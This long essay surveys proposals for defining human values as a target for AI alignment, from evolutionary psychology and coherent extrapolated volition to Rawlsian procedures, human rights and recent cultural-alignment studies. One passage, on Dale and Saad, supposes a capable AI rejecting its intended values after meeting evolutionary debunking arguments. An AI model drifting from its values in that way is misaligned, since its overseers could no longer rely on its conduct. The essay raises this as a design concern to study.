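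### Typical evolved traits

In *A Plea for Human Nature*, Machery (2008) accepts that Hull refuted the idea of a human essence but defends a more modest idea of human nature. On his "nomological" account, human nature is the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. A trait can be part of human nature even if other species share it or some humans lack it. The table applies this definition to examples from the 2008 paper and from Machery's 2012 reply to a critic.

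| Trait | Widespread? | Explained by biological evolution? | Part of human nature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity to speak | Yes, though a child who never meets language won't develop it | Yes | Yes |
| Believing that water is wet | Yes | No, each person learns it | No |
| Knowing the rules of football | In many places | No, people pass them on | No |
| Men's preferences in a mate, if they evolved differently from women's | In one sex | Yes | No |

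Shame probably developed from an emotion that the common ancestors of humans and great apes already had. The belief that water is wet also depends partly on evolution, which gave people the sense of touch, but it isn't a modified version of an older trait.

Machery adds that human nature in his sense isn't normative, so there is nothing wrong with a person who lacks part of it. He gives bias against outsiders as an example of a trait that might belong to it. A developer therefore can't treat his account as a standard of conduct.

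As a description, this account of human nature favours the present less than a simple headcount would. Most adults alive today can read, but reading spread through teaching, so it isn't part of human nature on this account. Somebody still has to decide what "most humans" means. Only about a third of the world's adults can easily digest fresh milk, mainly because their ancestors kept herds, and hardly anyone could before farming. If populations with this ability grew much faster than others, it could become typical of humans even though no individual had changed. Machery's 2012 version requires a trait to be common across most cultures as well as among most people, which stops one populous group from determining what counts as human nature. He also accepts that human nature can change, so any description of it needs to specify the period it covers.

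Finding out whether a trait evolved is harder than counting who has it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that people learn from one another how to imitate, much as they learn to read. Machery agrees that if she is right, imitation isn't part of human nature either. Researchers can't settle such a case by studying people from only one country, because everyone there may have learned the same thing.

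### Lewens and Kronfeldner on whether to keep the term

Tim Lewens, a philosopher at Cambridge, objected that Machery had no good reason to leave traits typical of one sex out of human nature, though evolutionary researchers usually include them. Machery replied that if these traits counted, those of regional populations and eventually of single families would have to count too, and the idea of human nature would become useless. He assigns sex-typical traits to the nature of human males or human females instead.

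Limiting human nature to traits that humans share keeps the definition simple, but it excludes the capacity to become pregnant, which is as much a product of evolution as walking upright. An AI system based only on shared traits would not account for that capacity.

Machery gave up one of his arguments, which compared human nature to the entries in a field guide to birds. Lewens (2024), in *Matteo Mameli's Why Human Nature Matters and Marco J Nathan's The Quest for Human Nature*, explains that the comparison fails because a field guide lists features that are easy to see and that set one species apart from others. The human ability to learn from other people is hard to see from a distance, and many animals have it to some degree, but it has shaped human life more than almost any feature a field guide would list.

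Lewens (2012), in *Human nature*, holds that biology supports only a very permissive notion of human nature, covering all the reliable dispositions of the species. He argues that this notion gives no ethical guidance about whether to enhance people biologically, since humans have already altered their nature many times, and he would rather leave the term out of that debate. Ramsey (2012), in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement*, accepts Lewens's criticisms of Machery but thinks a different account of human nature could still be informative.

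In *What's Left of Human Nature?* (2018), Maria Kronfeldner discusses how the idea of human nature has long been used to treat some groups as less than fully human, and she leans towards dropping the idea. She separates the questions of who belongs to the species, what its members are typically like and why they are like that. People who use one term for all three can slide from "most people marry" to "marriage is human nature" to "something is wrong with her if she doesn't want to".

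The philosopher Marco Nathan objects that nobody can argue for racial or gender equality without some notion of shared humanity. Lewens answers that an account of what most humans are like can't provide that notion, because it leaves some humans out. He adds that a foundation for justice may have to come from elsewhere. Matteo Mameli suggests that common humanity is something to construct, from traits that everyone could develop with the right institutions. That is an attractive aim, but people would first have to agree on the traits, and studying which ones humans already share would not settle the choice.

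### Evolved psychology as a target for AI

One contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, has proposed using evolution to define what AI should aim at. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines "human values" as the adaptations humans have evolved about which outcomes to prefer. It offers this definition as an alternative to extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI follow what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer.

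Some of these adaptations are simple likings, for flowers, parks and temperatures of about 24°C. Others concern honesty, or freedom within limits. The author also distinguishes what a person wants for herself, which might include all the money in every bank in town, from evolved compromises, such as fairness, that let people live together. He doesn't claim that evolutionary psychologists have already worked out the list of adaptations. He concedes that much of the field consists of plausible but untested stories, and that advanced AI systems would have to do most of the remaining research.

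He argues that evolved intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, settling some comparisons and leaving others open. A utility function gives every outcome a score and so ranks them all. Suppose a woman's parents have found her a husband, and there are four possible futures: she decides whether to marry him, the two families decide but she can refuse, a matchmaker decides, or everyone on Earth dies. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank these without ties. If evolved intuitions establish only that the last is the worst, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings remain, one for each possible ranking of the three ways to decide the marriage.

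The author accepts this result and thinks societies can strike different balances between individual rights and group cohesion. His definition therefore avoids favouring one culture on such questions by leaving them open. It would rule out an AI that killed everyone, but a developer would have to find another basis for the chatbot's advice to the woman.

The proposal is less neutral about who counts. The author argues that our evolved sense of fairness gives equal consideration to every member of the social group, and that this group is all of humanity in a world connected by trade. A commenter objected that the evolved group is "my tribe", and that concern for everyone is a late and strange development. The author agreed that this was so on the savannah, but replied that intelligent people in a world with nuclear weapons have good reason to treat the whole species as their tribe.

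They do have good reason, but it comes from thinking about present circumstances and isn't an adaptation. If bias against outsiders evolved too, the definition includes it alongside fairness, and choosing between them requires some other basis. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports the commenter. It points out that many early societies were not universalist and credits Christian belief in the equality of souls with an important part in ending most slavery. Universalism is less tied to one religion than this suggests, since the Chinese thinker Mozi argued for impartial concern for everyone in the fifth century BCE. But if concern for everyone grew out of arguments like his, a developer won't find it by studying adaptations alone.

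The author says in the comments that he hasn't specified what to do if, for instance, 2 to 4% of people have gene variants that give them different evolved values. Counting only the values that the great majority share would leave these people out. A company makes the same choice about weighting when it averages its raters' judgements.

### Whether the ancestral environment becomes the standard

Evolutionary psychologists call the conditions a species adapted to its "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". For humans, the LessWrong author describes this as the life of Middle Stone Age foragers on the African savannah and the southern African coast. He thinks our values suit farming less well and industrial life less well still. A taste for sugar and fat, for example, helped foragers but can kill office workers. Evolutionary psychologists call this kind of poor fit "mismatch".

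The author doesn't want AI systems to restore Stone Age life or always obey Stone Age appetites, although this approach appears to make one period the standard for all later ones. When an evolved value now does serious harm and there is no easy fix, he wants the systems to discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and had thought for longer. Another commenter pointed out that this continues extrapolated volition rather than replacing it, and the author admitted that his title had oversimplified.

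The ancestral environment explains where values came from, but people decide on later reflection which of them to act on. The proposal therefore favours the Palaeolithic less than it first seems to, but it also relies less on evolution to define human behaviour. Contraception shows why the final decision has to rest on reflection. A couple who could support six children and choose to have none are behaving maladaptively in evolutionary terms, but hardly anyone would want an AI system to correct them.

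The description of the ancestral environment is also open to question. In *Adapting Minds* (2005), the philosopher David Buller argued that our ancestors never faced one stable set of problems to which a single human psychology could have adapted. They lived in different climates and among different neighbours, and the social problems they posed for one another changed as their minds changed. Evolution also continued after farming began. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread within the past 10,000 years, or about 400 generations.

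The varied archaeological record supports Buller's view of how people lived. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, had already replied to this kind of objection. They defined the environment of evolutionary adaptedness as a statistical composite of the conditions that shaped each adaptation, not as a particular place or time. Infants needed care and some plants were poisonous wherever people lived, so adaptations to those facts don't require a single way of life. This reply works for the most general features of human life, but it doesn't help with the balance between a daughter's wishes and her parents', because nobody knows what the composite would be. Milk digestion is better evidence that bodies have kept evolving than that minds have.

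Buller also had a broader objection, which Kaji and Nakao explain in *人間本性と進化的説明* ("Human nature and evolutionary explanation"). He thought that evolutionary psychologists were looking for a human essence and that their project was therefore fundamentally mistaken. Machery answers that they need only typical evolved traits, which Hull's argument does not rule out. Machery seems right, since a psychologist can study the fear of sudden noises without claiming that everybody has it.

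### Whether an evolutionary origin undermines a value

Learning that a value evolved might make someone trust it less. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate why with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, we likewise have no good reason to think that our values are correct, because natural selection shaped them by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was right.

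Some philosophers apply this argument to all moral values. Dale and Saad consider that version the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what we believe. Other philosophers apply it to particular values, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. Dale and Saad don't claim that any of these arguments succeed, but they argue that developers need a plan for them, because a capable AI system will encounter them and might change its values in response.

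The origin of a value isn't enough to decide whether to discard it, since bias against strangers and love for one's own children both evolved. Dale and Saad describe an AI system that learns to reject the preference for our own species because it stems from tribal instincts, then also rejects sound beliefs about the importance of friends and family. Anyone who wants to keep some evolved values and drop others is relying on a judgement about which are good.

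Such arguments can also affect whose preferences count. Dale and Saad suggest that if people are biased against digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors, excluding those minds' preferences might be unjustified. The LessWrong author starts from a similar account but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks moral concern evolved to help evolved creatures cooperate, so it is a mistake to extend it to AI systems that we can build to serve us. The two sides could agree about the evolutionary history and still disagree about what it implies for AI.

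Dale and Saad prefer AI systems to respond cautiously to debunking arguments, because a system that responds too little makes an error that people can correct later, while one that responds too much could become dangerous. They therefore suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. In their toy version, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense.

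The plan depends on the members making different mistakes, but three copies of one model have learned from the same text and may share its blind spots, whatever parts they play. Doing nothing is also safer for some decisions than for others. If the parliament can't agree to take a life, the person stays alive, but if it can't agree on how to answer the woman, she gets no advice, and in practice someone will have chosen a default reply.

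### What people would do in each environment

Human nature can also be defined as a set of shared dispositions rather than shared behaviours. Each disposition has the form "in environment E, develop behaviour B". Biologists call the pattern that links environments to the traits that develop in them a reaction norm. The German zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced the idea in 1909 after raising several strains of water flea on different amounts of food. Head height varied with the amount of food, and the effect differed between strains, so no single height was the natural one.

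The same reasoning applies to how far people defer to their families. Let E be the share of the cost of a misfortune, such as an illness, that relatives usually cover, and let w be the weight that a woman gives to her relatives' opinions, from 0 to 1. For the woman in the marriage example, suppose that growing up in environment E leads to

w = 0.2 + 0.6E

Her cousin is less sensitive to such things, and her weight is 0.5 wherever she grows up. (All these figures are invented.)

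| Relatives cover | The woman's weight | Her cousin's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of costs | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 50% of costs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% of costs | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Someone who met them in a city with good public insurance would call the cousin more dutiful, but someone who met them in a village where relatives pay for nearly everything would say the opposite. Neither is more dutiful by nature, because the comparison depends on where they grew up.

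As a description, this favours no period. Foragers, farmers and office workers all do what people with human dispositions do in their circumstances, and nobody has to decide which of them is typical. Ramsey defends a related view in *Human Nature*, where he identifies human nature with the patterns in how people develop over their lives. He rejects essences, and he also rejects attempts to sort traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't. The LessWrong author also allows for conditional values. If people who grew up in danger consistently cared more about social cohesion, he would count that tendency itself as a human value.

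Evidence for any particular reaction norm is hard to collect because researchers can't observe people in Palaeolithic environments and can seldom assign children to different upbringings. One exception is the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian orphanages either to foster families or to the usual institutional care. At four and a half, the fostered children averaged 81 on an intelligence test, compared with 73 for the others.

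The environment also has to include people's history. Achuar and Quichua players in one Ecuadorian community made very different offers in the ultimatum game, although they faced the same chance of refusal. A researcher can account for this by adding each group's customs to the description of E, but finding that people raised as Quichua behave like Quichua adds little to what we know. The definition is most informative when it links behaviour to a few features that many societies share, such as insurance or danger.

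A reaction norm can't determine which environment an AI system should favour, because it gives a result for every environment, including plantations where free people grew up thinking slavery was normal. Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to introduce public health insurance that would lower E from 90% to 10%. Women like the one in the example would give their relatives' opinions a weight of 0.26 with the insurance and 0.74 without it. Either way, their circumstances would have produced their values, so an instruction to respect those values wouldn't settle whether to introduce the insurance.

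Knowledge of reaction norms still helps whoever makes that decision predict how each choice will affect people. The Romanian study is a strong reason to move children out of orphanages, but that reason also depends on the value judgement that children should be able to learn well. People from almost any culture could accept this judgement, but it is not a finding about dispositions.

### Doing without "human values"

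Alexey Turchin, who writes about AI safety, argues that "human values" don't exist as something a machine could discover. He sees them as descriptions that observers choose, just as one observer calls a ridge with three summits one mountain and another calls it three. By contrast, a programmer can give a machine a goal that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Turchin thinks human values would be real only if scientists could find a brain region that stored them as rules. He also doubts that what people say, think, feel and do would all point to the same values.

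Part of Turchin's evidence is that situations often predict behaviour better than values do. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson had about 40 students at a Princeton seminary walk past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had plenty of time, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Turchin also cites social psychologists who put the correlation between a person's past behaviour and their behaviour in a new situation at 0.3 at most. He also mentions the Stanford Prison Experiment, but it is weaker support because recordings from the time show that the organisers coached the guards.

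Turchin is right that nobody should expect to find a list of values in the brain, but a summary of people's values can be useful and accurate without being a separate thing. A ship's centre of gravity isn't one of its parts, for example, but an engineer needs to know it to load the ship. Observers may summarise human values differently, but the facts about people limit which summaries are accurate.

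The low correlation is also less damaging than it looks, because it concerns single acts. If any two acts by the same person have a correlation of r, the correlation between the average of n acts and the average of another n comparable acts is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3 and n = 20, this is 6 / 6.7, or about 0.90. The psychologist Seymour Epstein similarly showed in 1979 that people's behaviour is much more consistent when averaged over many days. A value such as kindness may therefore be a good guide to how a student treats people over a year, even if it is a poor guide to whether she stops on one particular morning. But the formula assumes that the acts are comparable, and a person who moves from a village to a city may not keep the same average.

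The students who hurried past may still have valued kindness, since people were waiting for them and they may also have valued being on time. Observers can't tell what people value from a single act, but there may still be values to infer.

Turchin recommends using the idea of human values very cautiously or replacing it, and paying more attention to approaches that don't need it, such as confining AI systems or limiting what they can do. This is sensible for preventing the worst outcomes. *Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar point in response to the question "aligned to whom?", arguing that nobody has to settle moral philosophy before trying to stop an AI from killing everyone. But these approaches don't determine how an AI should answer the woman's question.

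## Defining human values by a procedure or by community

Human values can be defined by a procedure for finding them instead of a list, such as asking what people would want after long reflection or which rules everyone could accept. This seems fairer than choosing the values in advance, but someone still has to decide whom to include, how to consult them, how to weight their answers and which period to start from. Researchers who define values separately for each community face the same decisions.

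### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the most ambitious procedure, intended for a future AI far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

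The AI would work out the volition of everyone now alive by asking what people would want under four conditions:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes.
- They thought faster, and so noticed arguments and solutions that would otherwise take them weeks to find.
- They were more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition doesn't include the murder.
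- They had grown up farther together, influencing one another instead of reflecting alone.

The AI would then act only where these improved wishes agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Where people's wishes diverge, it should keep their options open. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying it should "only act on the coherent parts". He accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the project should stop.

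Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page from a website about AI alignment, gives the example that nearly everyone would want an AI not to kill them, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the killing and let people choose their own pizza.

An arranged marriage would probably count as a pizza topping in this sense, because Yudkowsky preferred a few background rules to managing individual lives. He also warned people helping a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to after hearing an explanation. A chatbot that followed this advice could tell the woman that her suitor already has a wife, but couldn't overrule her on the grounds that a wiser version of her would choose differently. Yudkowsky didn't extend the warning to superintelligent systems, and Arbital's page describes the procedure as far too difficult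 for a first attempt at building one, so it is a distant ideal rather than a method developers can use now.

### An AI built by ancient Greeks

Arbital's page asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. It suggests that if they had programmed in their own values, they would have told the machine to maximise glorious deaths in battle. This is a caricature, since in the *Odyssey* the ghost of Achilles says he would rather be a poor man's hired labourer than king of all the dead. But the question is still a good test, because advice that would have saved the Greeks from their mistakes might also help us avoid our own.

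Programming today's values into an AI fails this test, however good those values seem to us. Letting an AI's values change freely also fails, because not every change is an improvement. Arbital proposes specifying which kinds of change count as improvements, such as learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

This might not have worked in Athens. Aristotle had education, leisure and opponents who told him that slavery was contrary to nature, and he defended it anyway. More thinking of the same kind might not have changed his mind. The procedure's better safeguard is that it would have started with everyone alive at the time, so enslaved people would have had a say. Their objections were presumably stronger than their owners' wish for convenience. The Greeks' choice of whom to include could have mattered as much as how long they reflected.

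The Greeks might also have rejected the result if they had seen it. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists of that time would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A veto for the system's builders would therefore protect the prejudices of their time, but without any check a technical error could be catastrophic. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. Restricting the judge to that answer would limit how much one period could impose on later ones, although the judge would still belong to a period.

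### Whose idea of improvement

"Knew more" is the easiest of the four conditions to defend across cultures. For example, the people in Madagascar who told Astuti and Bloch that incest makes crops fail want to save the harvest, so they have a reason to want to know whether it does.

But people can disagree about what counts as knowledge. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy, and the extrapolation assumes he will come to see this as a myth. A designer would say Fred has learned something, whereas his neighbours would say he has lost his faith. The order in which someone hears facts and arguments may also affect her conclusions, and no order is obviously neutral.

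The condition "thought faster" suits people who settle moral questions by argument. Someone who thinks that wisdom comes from practice, ritual or caring for others might not see a faster-thinking version of herself as an improvement.

"The people we wished we were" uses each person's own ideal instead of imposing one on everybody. Depending on her wishes, a woman would become more independent or a more devoted daughter. This treats cultures more equally, but it also preserves whatever each culture has taught people to wish for. If a woman grew up ashamed of her ambitions, the procedure might leave her with fewer of them, unless learning more had first removed the shame.

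Yudkowsky also believes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years. Many people would agree, but they are judging from the present. The procedure doesn't strictly require this belief, and it is meant to find mistakes we can't yet see. Still, Arbital's page concedes that terms such as "know more" seem value-laden, and suggests that an AI would have to learn what people mean by them. People with different ideas of wisdom would teach it different meanings.

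### Whether every starting point leads to the same result

If reflection led everyone to the same values, it wouldn't matter whether the AI started with Palaeolithic foragers, Neolithic farmers or people alive today. A toy model shows what this depends on. Let w be the weight that people give to parents' wishes when a daughter marries, from 0 to 1. Perhaps reflection corrects mistakes, so that each round takes people halfway to some common value, here 0.4:

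new w = w + (0.4 − w) / 2

Or perhaps people mostly find arguments for what they already believe, so that reflection strengthens their existing leaning:

new w = 3w² − 2w³

All the starting weights in this table are invented.

| Starting group | Starting weight | After three rounds of correction | After three rounds of strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palaeolithic foragers | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
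| People alive today | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Neolithic farmers | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky allows for both possibilities and thinks it unlikely that everyone would arrive at a single grand theory of ethics. He still gives two reasons to expect some agreement. Disputes that rest on factual errors should disappear, and hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. This reasoning is plausible for wishes such as not being killed, but it helps less in the case of a daughter and her parents, who already wish each other well.

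Nobody could try the experiment with Palaeolithic people either. Yudkowsky envisaged a detailed model of each person's mind, and archaeologists can't reliably infer even one value from an artefact such as a necklace.

Arbital's page gives several reasons for starting with the living. They form a simple group that everyone now involved could agree on, and after reflection they could still decide to give the dead a say. The page adds that the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't complain about being left out. That is a reason of convenience, and it would equally excuse ignoring an uncontacted tribe. The page gives a better reason for including such tribes, which is that they will live in the future that the AI shapes. The dead will not live in that future, and a Palaeolithic forager could accept that as a reason for leaving her out.

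One reader commenting on the page lists other possible weightings, such as counting everyone who has ever lived equally, giving weight to future generations, or weighting people by their present influence, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice. The argument that people should count because they will be affected also supports counting future generations, whom nobody can consult.

### Principles that people could accept

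Political philosophers have long looked for fair rules for people who will never agree about what is good. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies their work to AI. He distinguishes aligning a system with someone's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. If the woman asks for help writing a letter of acceptance, an AI aligned with her instructions helps her write it, while one aligned with her interests might first ask whether she is sure. Coherent extrapolated volition is a form of alignment with ideal preferences.

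Gabriel thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than the true ones. In his summary for DeepMind (2020), he points out that even if we became very confident in one moral theory, other people would still disagree with it. He considers three ways to find such principles: an overlapping consensus, a veil of ignorance, and social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of combining people's views.

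The American philosopher John Rawls developed the first two ideas. In an overlapping consensus, people accept the same rule for different reasons. A Muslim might hold that an adviser mustn't lie because God forbids it, a Buddhist because lying causes suffering, and an atheist because lying is disrespectful.

Gabriel looks for principles acceptable to a wide range of "reasonable" views, so the result depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. For Rawls, reasonable people accept that others are free and equal, which many defenders of hierarchy in farming societies did not. People enslaved in those societies would have had good reason to accept this standard, even if a slaveholder might complain that it favours a later period.

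People behind a veil of ignorance choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. In Rawls's version, they also don't know which generation they belong to. Someone who might turn out to be the daughter, the father or the suitor has a reason to choose rules that all three could accept.

Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tried a simple version in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Participants played a game about harvesting trees in which some players had better plots than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. Those who didn't know which plot they would get were more likely to have the assistant prioritise the worst-off player, and to stand by their choice once they knew. This is good evidence that the veil changes people's choices, but agreement in a game about trees may not carry over to disputes about family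 or religion.

People might disagree even behind the veil of ignorance. Suppose policy X gives 80% of users a benefit of 6 and the rest a benefit of 1, while policy Y gives everyone 4. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who do not know who they will be should choose the policy with the higher average benefit, which is X, with an average of 5. Rawls argued that they should choose the policy that is best for the worst-off, which is Y, because the worst-off get 4 instead of 1.

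Michael Sandel objected that the veil relies on a view of people as choosers who exist apart from their families and faiths. If the woman regards being a daughter as part of who she is, setting it aside won't reveal what she really wants. Rawls later replied that the veil was a device for choosing political rules, not a theory of the self. That reply works for rules about who may force whom, but it makes the veil less useful for deciding what advice to give her.

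Choosing any procedure brings in moral beliefs, as the description of the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* acknowledges. Gabriel doesn't claim to have found a neutral procedure. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) note a long-standing worry that technology can lock in particular values and forms of authority, which gives designers some responsibility to seek widely endorsed aims. They add that most technical work considers one person with one AI system, although the harder problems concern whole societies.

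### Human rights as a shared minimum

Human rights are the most developed candidate for an overlapping consensus. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Article 16 requires the "free and full consent" of both spouses to a marriage. This rules out forcing a woman to marry but gives no guidance on whether she should consent.

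Critics doubted from the beginning that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was universal. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association asked how such a declaration could apply to everyone and not just express the values of Western Europe and America. Most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and had no vote on it.

Defenders of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights point out that its drafters included, besides Americans and Europeans, Charles Malik of Lebanon, Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile and Peng-chun Chang of China, who helped to keep references to God and nature out of the first article. Some disputes also divided non-Western countries from one another. Saudi Arabia abstained, objecting to provisions on marriage and on changing one's religion, but delegates from Pakistan, also a Muslim country, spoke in favour of both. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain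 reported that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

The Western origin of much of the wording is therefore a weak objection on its own, because where an idea came from doesn't determine who has reason to accept it. Anti-colonial movements used the language of rights against European governments, and in 1999 the anthropologists' association adopted a declaration supporting human rights.

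The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is harder to defend as a standard for all periods. Article 24 includes a right to periodic holidays with pay, which would have meant nothing to a forager. Protection from torture and slavery depends much less on a particular kind of economy, and victims in any period had reason to want it. A standard limited to such protections favours one period less than the full declaration does, but it also gives a chatbot less guidance.

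### Norms for an AI's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the target of alignment. Preferences don't capture the reasons behind people's values, and people can't always rank values as different as loyalty and independence. They propose aligning an AI system with norms that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on.

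We already judge human advisers this way. A good doctor has to be honest, competent and discreet, but she doesn't need to share her patient's religion. The woman and her parents might disagree about the marriage and still agree that a chatbot shouldn't lie, repeat her secrets or take money from the matchmaker. The proposal's main advantage over extrapolated volition is that it needs agreement on much less.

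But roles differ between societies too. A therapist usually avoids telling a client whom to marry, whereas an aunt or a matchmaker is expected to have an opinion. General-purpose AI assistants are too new to have long-established norms of their own, so developers have to borrow norms from older roles, and a company in California may think of the therapist first.

Only living people can actually negotiate, and the public-input projects described earlier reached only a few of them. Someone else has to guess what the dead, the very young and people not yet born would accept. Such guesses are most reliable for basic interests, such as not starving, and least reliable for matters like a daughter's duty to her parents, where the person guessing is most likely to rely on the assumptions of their own time.

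### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI represent several value systems instead of one average, doesn't require everyone to agree. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024):

| Form | What the chatbot would do for the woman | What someone has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Present the range of reasonable answers | Which answers are reasonable, and their order |
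| Steerable pluralism | Answer from a perspective that she or the developer selects | Which perspectives are available, and who selects |
| Distributional pluralism | Give different answers as often as people in some population would | Which population, and in which year |

The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate. That range changes quickly, so this definition depends on its period more obviously than most. Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys better than advice, because the woman would in effect get an answer chosen by lottery.

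Steerable and distributional pluralism both depend on linking values to a community. The claim "humans value obedience to parents" becomes "in this community, in this year, this share of people say they value it". As a description, this is hard to fault, because it makes no one's values the standard for anyone else's. It still requires good evidence about each community and a model that can use that evidence.

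### Telling a model which country to represent

The simplest way to link a model to a community is to name a country in the prompt. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey, 13 countries and seven languages. They asked four models each question in the local language, either without naming a country or naming it in one of three ways. For India, the user said "I am from India", told the model to answer as if it were from India, or asked how someone from India would answer.

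They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each model's plain English answer was from people's answers in that country, then subtracted the distance for the new answer. A positive result means the prompt moved the model's answer closer to those of the country's people.

| Model | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
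| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so even the best prompts closed only about a fifth of the gap. Using the local language without naming a country changed the models' answers but, on average, hardly moved them closer to people's answers. It moved Qwen's answers further away.

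Predictions improved most for religion. When asked to predict answers, GPT-5.4 ranked countries roughly correctly by how religious they are, but it greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and did not predict the high trust that people in China report. Predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States improved least. The models seem to predict the best-known contrasts between countries better than the details.

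The measure also makes the models look worse than they are. The 21,008 responses work out at one per model, question, country and type of prompt, and a single answer can't match a population that disagrees. If half a country chooses one end of a scale and half the other, every possible answer is 0.5 away on average. On an ordered scale, a model scores best by giving the population's median answer, however widely the other answers vary.

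Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should adapt when a user mentions her country. The difference between the prompts matters a great deal to the woman. Asking how a typical Indian would answer can produce a useful forecast, but she asked for advice, and she may have come to the chatbot because she isn't sure she agrees with the typical Indian.

### Retraining a model for particular groups

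Developers can also fine-tune a model, training it a little further on selected data. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three small models with survey respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States. They sorted the respondents into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model 100 times per group to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents worst of all.

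They then trained Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on answers from the five groups it matched worst, all of them American, using only questions that weren't about religion. Its error on the question about God fell by 16.8% on average for these groups and by about 10% for Slovaks, but rose by 50.2% for the Chinese groups. After the training, the five groups it matched worst were all older Chinese people.

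Training probably raised the model's answers for everyone. This suited the Americans, many of whom chose 10, but not the Chinese, about half of whom chose 1. After Qwen was trained on the answers of five Chinese groups, its error grew for four of them.

The 50% figure sounds worse than it is, because Bielik's error for Chinese groups was small to begin with. It rose from about 0.17 to 0.25, still below the 0.28 that remained for the Americans the training had helped. The study also covered only one survey question, three countries and two retrained models. But it clearly shows that an average alone can hide a rise like this, since the average change across all the groups outside the training was small and not statistically significant. Developers might avoid the problem by training a separate add-on for each community, or by penalising changes that make other groups worse off, but Czolgowski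 and Iyasele tested neither.

### Minorities, stereotypes and conflicts between communities

A community can treat its own members unfairly. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that governments that give cultural groups special rights often strengthen the older men who speak for those groups. Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, challenged a rule that denied membership to her children because their father was an outsider, although the children of men who married outsiders could belong. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts couldn't hear her claim, largely out of respect for the tribe's right to govern itself.

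AI developers can make the same mistake when they use surveys instead of consulting elders. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained their models on the most common answer in each group, which teaches a model to leave out people who disagree. They also had to drop nine of 72 possible groups because the survey included fewer than ten people from each.

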